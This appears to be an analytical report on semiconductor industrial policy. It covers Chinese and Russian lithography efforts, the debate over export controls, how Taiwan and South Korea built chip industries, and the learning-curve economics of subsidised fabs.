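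A forecast for EUV based on ASML's history relies on a single case. China could be faster because it knows which approaches worked. For example, ASML tried xenon in its light source before it settled on tin. China can also recruit people who built the originals, steal designs and spend public money without waiting for a business case. AI may speed up the software and simulation work. But SMIC has less experience than TSMC had when it helped ASML, and controls on etching and measurement tools make it harder to test a new scanner in a suitable fab. Large-scale EUV production before the mid-2030s would require China to be much faster than ASML, the only company that has done it.

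### Russia under stricter denial

Russia's economy is closer in size to a middle power's, with output roughly equal to Canada's. Since 2022, the United States, the European Union and Japan have barred nearly all sales of chipmaking equipment to Russia, which gives its fabs a strong reason to buy Russian tools.

The most advanced domestic lithography machine that Russia had completed by 2025 prints features of 350 nm, the process size Intel was using to make Pentium processors in 1995. The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center, near Moscow, developed it with Planar, a Belarusian company that has made lithography equipment since Soviet times. The Moscow city government announced the machine in March 2025 and promised a 130 nm successor for 2026. Russia's main chipmaker, Mikron, makes finer chips, down to about 90 nm, but on foreign equipment acquired before the ban.

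Russia's Institute for Physics of Microstructures in Nizhny Novgorod has proposed an EUV lithography machine that uses 11.2 nm light from xenon, with a timetable that runs to the late 2030s. It has not shown a complete machine.

Besides facing sanctions, Russia has failed to catch up because it invested little in chipmaking before 2022, many of its engineers have emigrated, and it can buy Chinese chips. Still, its fabs have had no legal Western supplier for more than four years, and their orders have been too small to support a modern scanner maker.

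### Other ways to print a chip

Several other methods would replace all or part of an ASML scanner. The table lists their main features, and the electron-beam figures come from the calculation below it.

| Method | Speed | Readiness | Export status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanoimprint | Up to about 100 wafers an hour from four linked units | On sale since 2023, with little use in volume production | On the American list if it prints features of 45 nm or less |
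| Single electron beam | About four days per wafer | Routine in research and mask-making | Precise machines are on the list |
| X-ray lithography | Unproven in a fab | Experimental | Scanners are on the list |
| EUV light from a particle accelerator | Could supply several scanners at once | No commercial installation | The scanners are on the list |

Nanoimprint presses a patterned mould into liquid resist, which ultraviolet light then hardens. It needs no projection lens and uses much less electricity than EUV. Canon of Japan sells the leading machine and says it can print 14 nm lines. But the mould has to carry the pattern at its final size, which makes it harder to produce than an optical mask, where the pattern is four times larger. A trapped particle can also damage the mould, which then repeats the defect on every later die. Memory chips tolerate this better than processors because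 they have many spare cells. A middle power on good terms with Japan could buy such a machine, but it would still rely on a foreign supplier. China has its own nanoimprint maker, Prinano, which announced its first delivery of a machine for chipmaking in 2025.

An electron beam draws the pattern directly on the resist, so it needs no mask at all. The difficulty is time:

time = dose × area ÷ beam current

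Electron beams write chip patterns slowly. At a dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, a beam of 100 nanoamperes takes 350,000 seconds, or four days, to write one layer of a 300 mm wafer if the pattern covers half the wafer, or about 350 cm². Reaching 100 wafers an hour would take nearly 10,000 such beams in parallel. Mapper, a Dutch company, tried to build a machine on this scale and went bankrupt in 2018, and ASML bought its patents. Electron beams could help a state make small numbers of simple chips for military use, but a frontier data centre needs tens of thousands of wafers with dozens of layers each.

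X-rays have shorter wavelengths than EUV light and could in principle print finer lines. Substrate, an American start-up, is trying to build an X-ray machine. Another American company, xLight, wants to generate EUV light in a particle accelerator and send it to ASML scanners, replacing only their light source. Researchers at Tsinghua University are working on a ring-shaped accelerator, 100 to 150 metres in circumference, to produce EUV light. An accelerator could be much brighter than a tin plasma, and many countries have physicists who know how to build one. Those countries would still need an EUV scanner's mirrors, stages and alignment systems, the parts that ASML's rivals lack.

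### Do controls speed up domestic toolmaking?

Broad American controls have encouraged Chinese fabs to remove American tools from their production lines, according to CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*. Fab managers used to risk their yield for little benefit if they chose an untested Chinese machine over a proven American one. Once the American government could cut off deliveries and repairs, the Chinese machine became the safer choice in some cases. Its maker then gained income and, just as usefully, a working fab in which to correct the machine's faults.

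Critics also doubt that the controls can last. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, accepts that they can delay China but argues that they cannot secure American leadership without sustained domestic investment. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws a similar lesson from CoCom, the body through which Western states coordinated technology controls in the Cold War. CoCom's list kept growing, which weakened enforcement, and the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. But it never built a competitive chip industry with them, which gives some support to those who favor controls.

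Supporters of tighter controls think the current rules give China the worst incentives from an American point of view. In CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), Janet Egan and Michelle Nie argue that Chinese engineers learn to build tools from the foreign machines they buy and the engineers who service them. Chiu makes the same point about immersion scanners. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) identifies those scanners as the main gap in the controls, since SMIC uses them to make chips the EUV ban was meant to prevent. In *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, Chen and Tozzi (2026) want the United States to persuade its partners to support stricter limits.

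The localisation rate rose from about 10% to 35% in the three years after the October 2022 controls, which at first sight supports the critics. In 2025, Chinese companies also gained world market share in deposition, etching and ion implantation tools, where American controls are strict, but lost share in every major category of assembly, testing and packaging tools, most of which the controls do not cover. This contrast suggests that controls hasten local toolmaking, but one year is a short test, and the boom in packaging for AI chips took place mainly outside China, which would have reduced the Chinese share in any case.

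Other causes contributed in those three years. China had subsidised toolmakers well before the controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that AMEC received an investment from China's national chip fund in 2015 and that Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. The government's later rule that fabs buy half of their new equipment at home would have helped Chinese toolmakers even if American tools had remained available. But the government might not have imposed such a costly rule on its chipmakers without the threat of further controls, so the effects of the rule and the controls are difficult to separate.

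Lithography is harder for both arguments to explain. Chinese fabs bought ASML's immersion scanners for well over a decade, with ASML engineers on site, and no Chinese company built a commercial copy. Learning from imported machines therefore had little effect on its own, contrary to CNAS's argument. SMIC began serious tests of a Chinese scanner only after the Netherlands restricted sales, which fits the customer argument. But the controls on EUV have been complete since 2019, and China has so far built one prototype. A guaranteed customer can give a company a reason to try to build a scanner, but the company still has to obtain the lenses.

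Without any controls, SMIC would probably have received the EUV scanner that the Dutch government licensed in 2018, and more after it. Huawei would still be ordering its best chips from TSMC. Naura and AMEC would have grown on subsidies, though more slowly, while SMEE would have struggled to interest anyone in an immersion scanner. The controls therefore most likely brought Chinese toolmaking forward by some years and held Chinese chipmaking back in the meantime. Critics of the controls mostly look at the sales of Chinese toolmakers, while supporters look at the advanced chips that China cannot make.

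### The same effect in a smaller market

The customer effect depends on how many machines domestic fabs would buy, because the development cost is spread across them. Immersion scanners sell for close to $90 million each. If a country spent $5 billion to develop one, an illustrative figure, the development cost would add about $15 million to the cost of each machine if it were spread over 343 machines, the number in China's advanced fabs. It would add more than $800 million to each if the country needed only the six that a typical leading-edge fab would use.

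Most middle powers could not offer many more buyers than that. All of Europe accounted for under 3% of the world's spending on chipmaking tools in early 2026. At that rate, in a market of $136 billion, its fabs would spend about $4 billion a year. If they spent a quarter of that on lithography, and all of that quarter on immersion scanners, they could buy 11 a year. South Korea and Taiwan buy far more tools, but Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC compete with the world's best chipmakers and would lose business if their governments made them use inferior scanners.

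Most middle powers also lack the pressure that export controls create, since they can still buy foreign tools. A government could create similar pressure with a purchasing rule like China's, but its fabs would bear the cost even though foreign suppliers would still sell to them. Good relations with the supplier states would not secure every component either. ZEISS's lithography subsidiary works exclusively with ASML, which owns 24.9% of it, and ASML bars its core suppliers from selling EUV parts to other companies. A friendly state trying to build its own EUV scanner would face these restrictions even if every government approved. Several states could combine their markets, but they would still need the parts.

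A middle power has a better chance if it concentrates on a single type of tool that it can sell worldwide. Besi of the Netherlands and EV Group of Austria, which make bonding machines for packaging, do not depend on fabs in their own countries. South Korean companies supply cleaning, deposition and bonding equipment to Samsung and SK Hynix, which can test a new machine on one step at a time. Such a company would give other countries a reason to keep trading with its home country, though that country would still depend on foreign scanners. A South Korean toolmaker would also still need an American licence to sell listed machines to China, the largest buyer.

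## How Taiwan and South Korea entered chipmaking

Taiwan and South Korea became leading chipmakers with imported tools and licensed technology. Taiwan's government built pilot plants and turned them into companies, including TSMC. South Korea's government steered loans to large conglomerates during the 1970s, and in 1983 one of them, Samsung, decided on its own to make advanced memory chips. Samsung took ten years to become the largest memory maker, while Taiwan took about forty to lead the world in making processors. A middle power that can buy tools still has some of the advantages these two had, but getting started now costs far more.

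### Japan's joint research programme

Both countries had Japan's example to draw on. In 1976 Japan's trade ministry brought together five rival companies, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, to work on the next generation of chips. The programme ran until 1980 and cost about 73 billion yen, according to METI, the ministry's successor. The government paid 29 billion of that, or roughly $120 million at the exchange rates of the time. Researchers from the companies shared a laboratory, but they worked there only on basic techniques that all five would need, and each company developed its own products.

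Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988. The programme probably explains only part of this rise. *The VLSI Research Project, 1976–1980* (Fransman, 2009) notes that Japanese companies had already narrowed the gap considerably by 1976, partly because of earlier government policies. METI puts direct subsidies to the five companies at no more than 0.5% of their sales between 1973 and 1984. That figure comes from company accounts and leaves out import protection and cheap loans, which also helped.

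The joint programme's effect on toolmakers is easier to trace. In the late 1970s American companies sold nearly 90% of the world's lithography machines. Most of these machines exposed a whole wafer at once, through a mask as large as the wafer. The programme aimed to develop a machine that would shrink the pattern and print one small area at a time, a type later called a stepper. Nikon, then known mainly for cameras, built the prototype. Shoichiro Yoshida, who led that work and later became Nikon's president, traced the company's success in the world market to it, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Impressive Achievements in Microfabrication Equipment*.

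Nikon released its own stepper in 1981, and Canon followed in 1984. The museum's *Development and Commercialization of Steppers (Nikon and Canon)* records that their lenses exposed a 15 mm square, compared with 10 mm for the machine from GCA, the American leader. Each exposure therefore covered more than twice the area. Between 1982 and 1989, the Japanese share of lithography sales rose from 38% to 70%, and the American share fell from 62% to 21%.

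Pieczulewski (1995), in *Benchmarking Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Development & Sourcing Practices Among Leading-Edge U.S. Manufacturers*, argues that Nikon and Canon succeeded because they were already skilled in optics, American suppliers neglected their customers, and chipmaking was growing fast in Japan. He accepts that the Japanese government's programme sped up their entry, but rejects the idea that the government had singled out lithography as an industry to dominate. The fast-growing home market is the hardest of these advantages to copy. By 1988 Japanese companies made half the world's chips, so Nikon and Canon had many of the largest buyers of steppers close by.

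### Taiwan's licence and pilot plant

In the early 1970s, foreign companies assembled and tested chips in Taiwan because labour was cheap, and one small local company made transistors. In 1973 the economics minister, Sun Yun-suan, merged three government laboratories into the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI). It had 400 employees, ten of them with doctorates, and a budget of NT$210 million (about $5.5 million at the time), according to Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan’s Chip Dominance*. Sun placed ITRI under the economics ministry instead of the science council so that officials would judge it by its usefulness to industry.

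In 1974 Pan Wen-yuan, an engineer at the American electronics company RCA, proposed that Taiwan license RCA's chip technology. Sun agreed to spend $10 million on the deal, nearly twice ITRI's first annual budget, and ITRI signed the contract in 1976. RCA supplied a process with features of about 7 microns (7,000 nm). It was already obsolete, but its age helped Taiwan because RCA had long since corrected its faults.

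The process made CMOS chips, which use little power. CMOS then had only about a tenth of the market, and ITRI's choice of it was controversial. CMOS later became the standard technology for processors and memory.

RCA also trained 37 Taiwanese engineers for up to a year at its American sites. They studied design, manufacturing, testing, quality control, purchasing and cost accounting. Robert Tsao, who worked on the project, told the Computer History Museum (2012) that its purpose was to transfer an industrial technology, not only to do research.

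ITRI's pilot plant made its first chips in 1977. RCA had guaranteed a yield of at least 17%, but the plant reached 70% to 80%, according to the US National Academies' *Taiwan’s Industrial Technology Research Institute*. The yield in RCA's own factories was 50%, according to Asterisk. Tsao credited the pilot plant's high yield to new equipment and a team that included several Princeton PhDs, who were overqualified for factory work. It also helped that most of the chips went into electronic watches, which did not need the newest technology.

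Taiwanese businesses still considered chipmaking too risky, so in 1980 the government created United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) out of ITRI and took 44% of the shares. ITRI gave UMC equipment, 31 staff and its first customer, a Taiwanese watchmaker. It also supplied masks, the templates for printing circuits, so the company did not have to order them from abroad. UMC began operating in 1982, and by 1985 it was Taiwan's most profitable company.

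ITRI kept improving its process, from 7 microns to 3 by 1983 and to 1 by 1988, but Taiwan still fell further behind Intel and Texas Instruments. Morris Chang, a former Texas Instruments executive who became ITRI's president in 1985, later explained that a research institute could not keep up with these companies without a commercial business and large sales.

### Why TSMC made chips only for others

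ITRI had been building a second plant for more advanced chips, and in 1987 it handed the plant to a new company led by Chang, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). According to the National Academies, the government held 40% of TSMC, the Dutch electronics company Philips held 26.6%, and employees and local investors held 19%. These stakes total only 85.6%, and other accounts put the government's share at about 48%.

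The state contributed more than its shareholding suggests. According to Tsao, ITRI spent five years and $100 million on the plant, trained 500 to 600 people for it, and then charged TSMC $2 million in rent while paying it $7 million to cover the cost. Tsao was running UMC, TSMC's main rival, so he had reason to stress how much help TSMC got. But nobody disputes that TSMC started with a working plant and trained staff that it had not paid for.

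TSMC would manufacture chips for other companies and design none of its own. People in the industry had talked about such a company for years, but most thought it would fail because nearly all chip companies had their own factories and it was unclear who the customers would be.

Taiwan owned few patents, and most patent disputes in the industry were about circuit designs, so a company that only manufactured chips was less exposed to them. Samsung, which sold its own chips, was more exposed. Texas Instruments sued it over memory patents in 1986, and Samsung ended up paying royalties.

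A foundry does not compete with its customers, so they have less to fear from sharing what they know. The American company VLSI Technology passed manufacturing techniques to TSMC because TSMC could not have made VLSI's chips without them. Other customers reported problems with their chips, and TSMC used the reports to improve its process. TSMC's engineers also learned more from constantly switching between products than they would have from making one.

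Finally, a foundry can fill its factory with many small orders. Suppose a plant must sell 10,000 wafers a month to cover its costs and a typical design company needs 500. Orders from twenty such companies would cover the plant's costs, even though none of them could afford to build it alone. Taiwan already had design companies too small to own a plant, and many more appeared once they could start without one.

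Philips helped TSMC through its early years, before there were enough such customers. It bought chips from TSMC and licensed key process technology to it. Philips's patent-sharing agreements with other companies also protected TSMC from lawsuits. Larger companies took TSMC seriously because of Philips's orders, and Intel and Texas Instruments later became customers.

UMC began to follow TSMC's model in 1995, using joint ventures to convert itself into a foundry, according to the Computer History Museum's *Tsao, Robert H. C. (Shin-Chen) oral history*. At first the two companies competed at similar levels of technology. Around 2000, UMC worked with IBM on a 130 nm process, while TSMC developed its own and got to market sooner. UMC has since stopped competing on the most advanced technology and now specialises in less advanced chips, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Inside Taiwan’s First Semiconductor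 Company* (2025). TSMC caught up with the industry's leaders around 2000 and moved ahead of Intel with its 7 nm process in 2018, 42 years after the RCA contract.

### Samsung and the memory market

South Korea, too, began by assembling chips for American companies, in the mid-1960s. Kim (1997) gives the most detailed account of what followed, in *The Evolution of Governance and the Growth Dynamics of the Korean Semiconductor Industry*. The military government of the early 1960s took control of the banks and used them in the 1970s to build up heavy industry. Companies that entered favoured industries such as steel and shipbuilding could borrow at interest rates below inflation, as long as they exported almost from the start. These loans made up about 60% of the large banks' lending.

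Little of this money went into chips, but it helped create the chaebol, conglomerates controlled by their founding families. By the early 1980s the ten largest accounted for a fifth of South Korea's industrial production. The chaebol could afford to enter an industry in which companies lose money for years.

Samsung already made simple chips, having bought a struggling private chipmaker in the 1970s. In February 1983 its founder, Lee Byung-chul, committed the group to making memory chips. Samsung chose DRAM, the working memory of computers, because the market was large and the designs were relatively simple. Japanese companies had also shown that a latecomer could catch up in DRAM.

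Samsung licensed designs for 64-kilobit and 256-kilobit memory chips from Micron, an American company, and other memory technology from Sharp of Japan. It had a working 64-kilobit chip by November 1983. By 1985 it had designed its own 1-megabit chip, with help from engineers at a California subsidiary.

The market then collapsed. The price of a 64-kilobit chip fell from about $3 in mid-1984, shortly before Samsung started exporting, to $0.30 a year later. In 1984 and 1985 Samsung invested three times as much in chips as it earned from selling them, and by the end of 1986 it had lost about $250 million. Most American DRAM makers left the business in these years. Samsung stayed because its telecommunications and consumer electronics businesses funded the chip business, and it kept building factories and developing the next generation of chips.

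A trade dispute between the United States and Japan rescued Samsung. The United States accused Japanese companies of selling memory chips below cost, and the companies cut production under a 1986 agreement and the threat of tariffs. Demand for computers rose at the same time, and 256-kilobit chips ran short. From late 1987, prices climbed so steeply that Samsung earned back five years of investment in about one year. Samsung was lucky that the shortage occurred, but it could profit only because it had factories ready.

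Hyundai had more difficulty, which suggests that a conglomerate's money was not enough by itself. It was new to electronics and began with a type of memory that was harder to make. It then bought designs from a small American company, but fewer than 30% of the 256-kilobit chips it made from them worked. From 1986 it learned the process by manufacturing memory for Texas Instruments, much as TSMC learned from its customers. It first made a profit in 1988.

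The government's joint research programme to develop a 4-megabit DRAM came after Samsung's breakthrough and ran from August 1986 to March 1989. Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar (now LG) paid about $47 million and public bodies about $50 million. ETRI, the public research institute that coordinated the work, says South Korea was far behind the leading countries when the institute was established in 1985, and calls the project a driving force in the country's rise.

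Kim rates the programme less highly. Unlike the Japanese companies, the South Korean ones never shared a laboratory, because Samsung was ahead and did not want to help its rivals. Samsung could have developed the chip without the programme, though perhaps more slowly. Hyundai and Goldstar gained more, since their engineers sat on the committees that reviewed Samsung's progress. The government also gave more cheap credit to whichever company did best and cut research money for those that missed their targets. The companies had developed the chip by February 1988, ahead of schedule.

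Throughout this period South Korea bought its tools abroad. In 1994 it still imported 91% of its chipmaking equipment, about half of it from Japan. A researcher at Hyundai told Kim this was an advantage because the company could pick the best machine from any country, while Japanese chipmakers tended to stay with their own suppliers. Samsung became the largest memory maker in 1993, and South Korea overtook Japan in memory in 1999, according to Shin (2015).

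### Chartered and Silterra

State backing did not always work. Singapore Technologies, a state-owned group, founded Chartered Semiconductor in 1987, the same year as TSMC, with two American chip companies as minority partners. Chartered became a foundry and for a time was the third largest in the world. But it could not pay to develop each new manufacturing process alone, so from 2002 it developed them with IBM. By 2008 TSMC's revenue was about six times Chartered's. Chartered lost money in most years of the 2000s. In 2009 the Singaporean state investor Temasek, which owned about 60% of the company, agreed to sell it to an Abu Dhabi state fund, and the fund merged it into GlobalFoundries.

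Malaysia started later than Taiwan and South Korea and ended up further from the frontier. In 1995, the government set up the company that became Silterra, which began production in 2001, during a deep slump in chip sales. Silterra licensed its early technology from the American company LSI Logic. It never moved far beyond processes of about 100 nm, and in 2021 Malaysia's sovereign wealth fund sold it for 273 million ringgit, about $65 million.

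| Entrant | Start | State's part | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's chipmakers | 1976 for the joint programme, after research that began in the early 1960s | 40% of the programme's cost | Lead in memory around 1980 |
| Samsung | 1983 | Earlier loans to conglomerates, later half of a research programme | Lead in memory in 1993, after 10 years |
| TSMC | 1976 for the RCA licence, 1987 for the company | Plant, training and the largest shareholding | Lead in processors in 2018, after 42 and 31 years |
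| UMC | 1980 | 44% of the shares, equipment and staff | Near the lead around 2000, then withdrew |
| Chartered | 1987 | State-owned parent | One or two generations behind; sold in 2009 |
| Silterra | 1995 | State owner | Several generations behind; sold in 2021 |

Chartered is the most useful comparison with TSMC, because the two had the same business model and started in the same year. TSMC had a large customer among its shareholders, a process already developed by a public institute, and nearby design companies that needed a foundry. Chartered had to find most of its customers abroad. Its reliance on IBM is a less convincing explanation for why it fell behind. UMC also fell behind after turning to IBM, but Samsung later worked with IBM on processors and kept up with the leading chipmakers.

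There are too few companies to clearly separate these causes from good management and luck. But the comparison does show that a government willing to own a foundry will not necessarily end up with a TSMC. The National Academies' *Competing Programs* lists founding chip companies among the standard tools of governments that wanted a chip industry.

### How much the state mattered

Scholars have drawn different lessons from these histories. Robert Wade argued in *Governing the Market* (1990) that East Asian governments, Taiwan's in particular, sped up growth by steering investment into industries that private investors would have avoided. Alice Amsden's *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) emphasized how South Korea's government disciplined the companies it subsidized. It required them to export in return, and a company cannot easily fake sales to foreign customers.

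In *Tiger Technology* (2000), John Mathews and Dong-Sung Cho focus on how latecomers learn. They argue that Taiwan and South Korea succeeded by finding existing technology, acquiring it and spreading it quickly. A public institute could organise this, as in Taiwan, or a conglomerate could, as in South Korea.

Economists such as Bela Balassa gave more credit to markets. They thought that East Asian countries grew because they traded with the world and kept their economies stable, and that most attempts to favour particular industries did little good or some harm.

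UMC is the best evidence for Wade's argument. Private companies had years to enter chipmaking after the pilot plant succeeded, but declined until the government took the largest risk. Without ITRI, Taiwan would probably have had no significant chipmaker in the early 1980s, and TSMC would have had no plant in which to start production.

The government's role is harder to classify in South Korea. K-Developedia, a South Korean archive on the country's development, says the government chose a few conglomerates in the 1980s and supported them with cheap credit, exclusive licences and import barriers. Kim finds no meaningful direct help for the chip business between 1983 and 1986, when Samsung nearly failed. The government was trying to intervene less and feared American complaints about unfair trade. It even persuaded Samsung to delay announcing its 256-kilobit chip.

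Kim relies heavily on company histories and interviews, which are likely to flatter the companies. But the dates support Kim's account, because the main research programme began only after Samsung had developed three generations of chips.

Part of this disagreement is about when to start the story. Samsung took the risk in 1983 and the government followed, but Samsung could take that risk because years of steered credit, starting in 1973, had helped to make the conglomerates rich. This longer history is less encouraging for a government that wants results soon. Steering credit to the conglomerates also left little for small companies, which Kim blames for South Korea's weakness in chipmaking tools and materials.

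Governments were worse at choosing industries than their success with chips suggests. ITRI's early choice of CMOS seems to have been partly luck, since one of its own engineers later thanked heaven for it. In 1982 Taiwan's government made biotechnology a priority with the help of similar expert advisers, but thirty years later the spending had produced little. France spent heavily on a national computer industry from the late 1960s but failed to produce a rival to IBM. Asterisk attributes France's failure to its decision to start with the most advanced products without an electronics industry that could absorb the technology.

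In both Taiwan and South Korea, state support was worth little to a company that did not perform, which fits Amsden's argument better than the other things they had in common. A South Korean company had to export to keep its cheap loans, and a Taiwanese company that received ITRI's technology gained nothing until it built a factory and sold chips. The state also did less as companies grew stronger. When ITRI started a programme for more advanced chips in 1990, UMC's chairman objected that it gave newer spin-offs an unfair advantage, and in 1993 the government ended ITRI's guaranteed budget.

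### What a middle power could repeat

Taiwan and South Korea's entry into chipmaking depended on conditions that no single government controlled. The table compares those conditions with the ones a middle power faces today, first if it can buy foreign tools and then if it cannot. All sixteen countries in Chatham House's comparison can buy them now, though a supplier state could prevent one from doing so by refusing licences.

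| Condition | Taiwan and South Korea | Middle power with tool access | Middle power without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools on open sale | Yes, from American and Japanese makers | Mostly, with licences for the best machines | No |
| Companies willing to license technology | RCA, Philips, Micron, Sharp | Yes for older processes, rarely for the newest | Unlikely, except perhaps from China |
| Access to American customers | Yes | Yes, though tariffs could limit it | Doubtful |
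| An affordable first plant | Yes | Only for older chips | Only with second-hand or home-made tools |
| A gap in the market | Foundry services in 1987, memory in 1987–88 | Possibly in memory and packaging | Mainly its own government's orders |

Access to chipmaking tools has changed least for countries on good terms with the suppliers. They can still equip a fab, though they need more paperwork than South Korea did in 1983 and depend more on the toolmakers' engineers afterwards.

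Licences for chipmaking technology are harder to get near the frontier. RCA was no longer a leading chipmaker when it sold its process to Taiwan's ITRI, and Micron was a small company that needed money when it licensed a memory chip design to Samsung. Today only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make the most advanced processors, and each would create a competitor by licensing its process. Companies that do not manufacture at the frontier are more willing to license, which is why IBM has licensed a 2 nm process to Japan's Rapidus. But IBM has not mass-produced chips with that process, so Rapidus, unlike ITRI, is not getting one that has already been debugged in a factory.

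American customers mattered to South Korea from the start. In 1988, most of its chip exports were made to order for foreign companies such as IBM and Intel, which sold or used the chips as their own. In 1994, it exported 90% of its chip production. A friendly middle power can still sell to such companies, but it would have to win them from TSMC. TSMC had no established foundry to compete with when it started.

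The cost of entry has changed most. ITRI's plant cost $100 million, which is about $300 million in today's money and was about 0.13% of Taiwan's annual output at the time. A leading-edge fab now costs around $30 billion, a hundred times as much after inflation, or nearly 3% of Saudi Arabia's annual output. The comparison is a little unfair because ITRI's plant was behind the frontier when it opened. Starting behind was part of the appeal, since a country could sell chips made with old technology at a profit and use the money to move up. A newcomer can still do this, but it would now compete with Chinese fabs that make older chips in huge quantities.

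New generations of chips arrived about as often in the 1980s as they do now. Memory makers introduced one about every three years, and TSMC's recent nodes have come two to three years apart. But Samsung began exporting memory chips less than two years after deciding to make them, so it could enter a generation while customers were still buying it. A fab in the United States now takes 38 months to build, so a newcomer that starts work on today's best process is likely to be a generation behind when its fab opens, and it will still have to learn to run the process well.

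The current shortage of memory resembles the one that saved Samsung. A country that already has a memory fab or a packaging company could use it to expand. A country starting from nothing would probably finish its factory around 2030, when SK Hynix's chief executive thinks the shortage may end, and could face a price collapse like the one Samsung faced in 1984. The factory would then need an owner willing to lose money for years. Shin points out that no country overtook South Korea in memory during its first two decades in the lead, even though the industry had changed leaders twice before.

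A middle power with tool access that began in 2027 would reach the frontier in 2037 at Samsung's pace, or in 2069 at Taiwan's. Samsung's pace is the less likely of the two, because Samsung needed to master only one relatively simple product, while an AI accelerator needs an advanced processor as well as memory and packaging.

Taiwan and South Korea learned to make chips on machines that already worked, and decades later they still import their scanners. Even Japan's chipmakers learned on American lithography machines before switching to ones from Nikon and Canon. A middle power without tool access would have to develop the machines and the chips together, which neither Taiwan nor South Korea tried. It would struggle to tell whether a bad wafer was caused by the scanner or by its own inexperience.

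## What subsidies buy in Japan, India and the European Union

Subsidies can pay for a fab and cover its losses until most of its chips work, but they are less effective at providing a working process or finding customers. Japan, India and the European Union can all buy chipmaking tools legally, so their recent programmes show what subsidies can achieve when access to tools is not the obstacle. Japan's Rapidus has EUV machines and about 2.6 trillion yen of state support, but it has delayed its AI data-centre chips to fiscal 2028 or later. India's first large fab is running late, and the EU lost its most advanced project when Intel cancelled a fab in Germany.

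### Why a new fab loses money

Chips get cheaper to make as a company makes more of them. Economists describe this with a learning curve:

cost = first cost × E^(−b)

E is experience, usually measured as the total number of chips or wafers made so far, and b sets how quickly costs fall. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time experience doubles, or 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%, and a company with ten times another's experience has slightly less than half the other's cost per chip.

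Most of the fall comes from better yield. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) cites industry accounts that as many as 90% of the chips in a new generation of memory may fail at first, and fewer than 10% later. It also cites an OECD estimate that yield accounted for about 80% of the cost of making a 64-kilobit memory chip in 1982.

A foundry cannot pass all of this cost to its customers. One contract required TSMC to achieve a yield of at least 65% on the first 300 wafers. A newcomer that offered worse terms would struggle to attract customers.

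The table applies this to the $30 billion fab described earlier, which has a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. The fab costs $3 billion a year over ten years, plus $1.2 billion a year to run. A wafer sells for $20,000 at an 80% yield, and customers pay proportionally less when fewer chips work.

| Yield | Revenue per year | Cost per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.2 billion | $4.2 billion | −$3.0 billion |
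| 40% | $2.4 billion | $4.2 billion | −$1.8 billion |
| 60% | $3.6 billion | $4.2 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| 80% | $4.8 billion | $4.2 billion | +$0.6 billion |

If the fab spent a year at each of the first three yields, it would lose $5.4 billion and then need nine years at 80% to earn it back. Newer processes would push down the fab's prices long before then. The example also optimistically assumes that the fab sells every wafer from the first day.

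### Measuring the learning curve

Companies rarely publish what a chip costs them, so economists have to work it out from prices. Irwin and Klenow used quarterly prices and shipments for 32 memory makers and seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992. They assumed that each company chose its output to maximise its profit over time, which gives

cost = price × (1 − market share ÷ 1.8)

where 1.8 measures how strongly demand responds to price. A company with 18% of the market and a price of $10 would therefore have a cost of $9. This is the cost after subtracting the value of what the company learns from making the chip, so it can be sensible to sell below the current cost of production.

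Irwin and Klenow found an average learning rate of 20%. Each chip a company made reduced its costs about three times as much as a chip made by a competitor, and it made no clear difference whether the competitor was in the same country. The average learning rate is more reliable than the rates for single generations of chips, which changed sharply when the two economists allowed for a steady trend in costs over time. The rate for 1-megabit chips fell from 18% to 1%, while the rate for 4-megabit chips rose from 19% to 32%.

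*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026; first issued in 2024) provides the most detailed recent estimates. It covers foundries, not memory makers, and uses 17,089 survey responses from companies that bought wafers between 2004 and 2019. The survey gives each foundry's country but not its name, so the paper treats each country as one foundry. This is reasonable for Taiwan, where TSMC dominates, but less so for the United States.

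The learning rate for foundries depends heavily on what counts as experience. It is 4.5% if a foundry learns only from its own output of the same technology, 12.4% if it can also learn from its other technologies, and 22.3% if it can learn from foreign foundries as well.

| | Irwin and Klenow | Goldberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | DRAM, 1974–1992 | Foundry chips, without memory, 2004–2019 |
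| Learning rate | 20% | 22.3% (plausible range 16% to 28%) |
| Value of another producer's chip, if one's own counts as 1 | About 0.3 | 0.14, for foreign foundries |
| Value of one's own experience with other generations | Large enough to matter in two of seven cases | 0.18 |

The higher rate is based mainly on the prices that late entrants charged. When Chinese foundries started making 90 nm chips, for example, they charged less than Taiwanese and Japanese foundries had when they started, and their prices then fell more slowly. Goldberg and colleagues infer that the Chinese foundries had already learned from the others.

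Subsidies could also explain the low starting prices. The estimates account for wages and constant subsidies, but not for extra support in a foundry's first years. Goldberg and colleagues point out that late entrants in other countries also started with low prices. This only partly answers the concern, because by their own estimates those countries subsidised their foundries too.

If the estimates are right, being cut off from foreign knowledge is expensive. Suppose a new foundry has made 200,000 wafers of a given technology and foundries abroad have made 5 million. Access to what the others have learned gives it the equivalent of 900,000 wafers of experience. Without that access, each wafer costs about 72% more. The exact figure depends on the volumes chosen here, but the higher cost helps explain why China has found it hard to catch up despite heavy spending.

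### What the estimates imply for a subsidy

A learning curve does not by itself justify a subsidy, because a company that keeps the benefit of what it learns has good reason to accept early losses, and investors have good reason to fund them. TSMC appears to do this. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that Taiwanese chip prices would be about 9% higher if foundries there ignored the future value of experience. A newcomer has to compete with these low prices while its own costs are at their highest.

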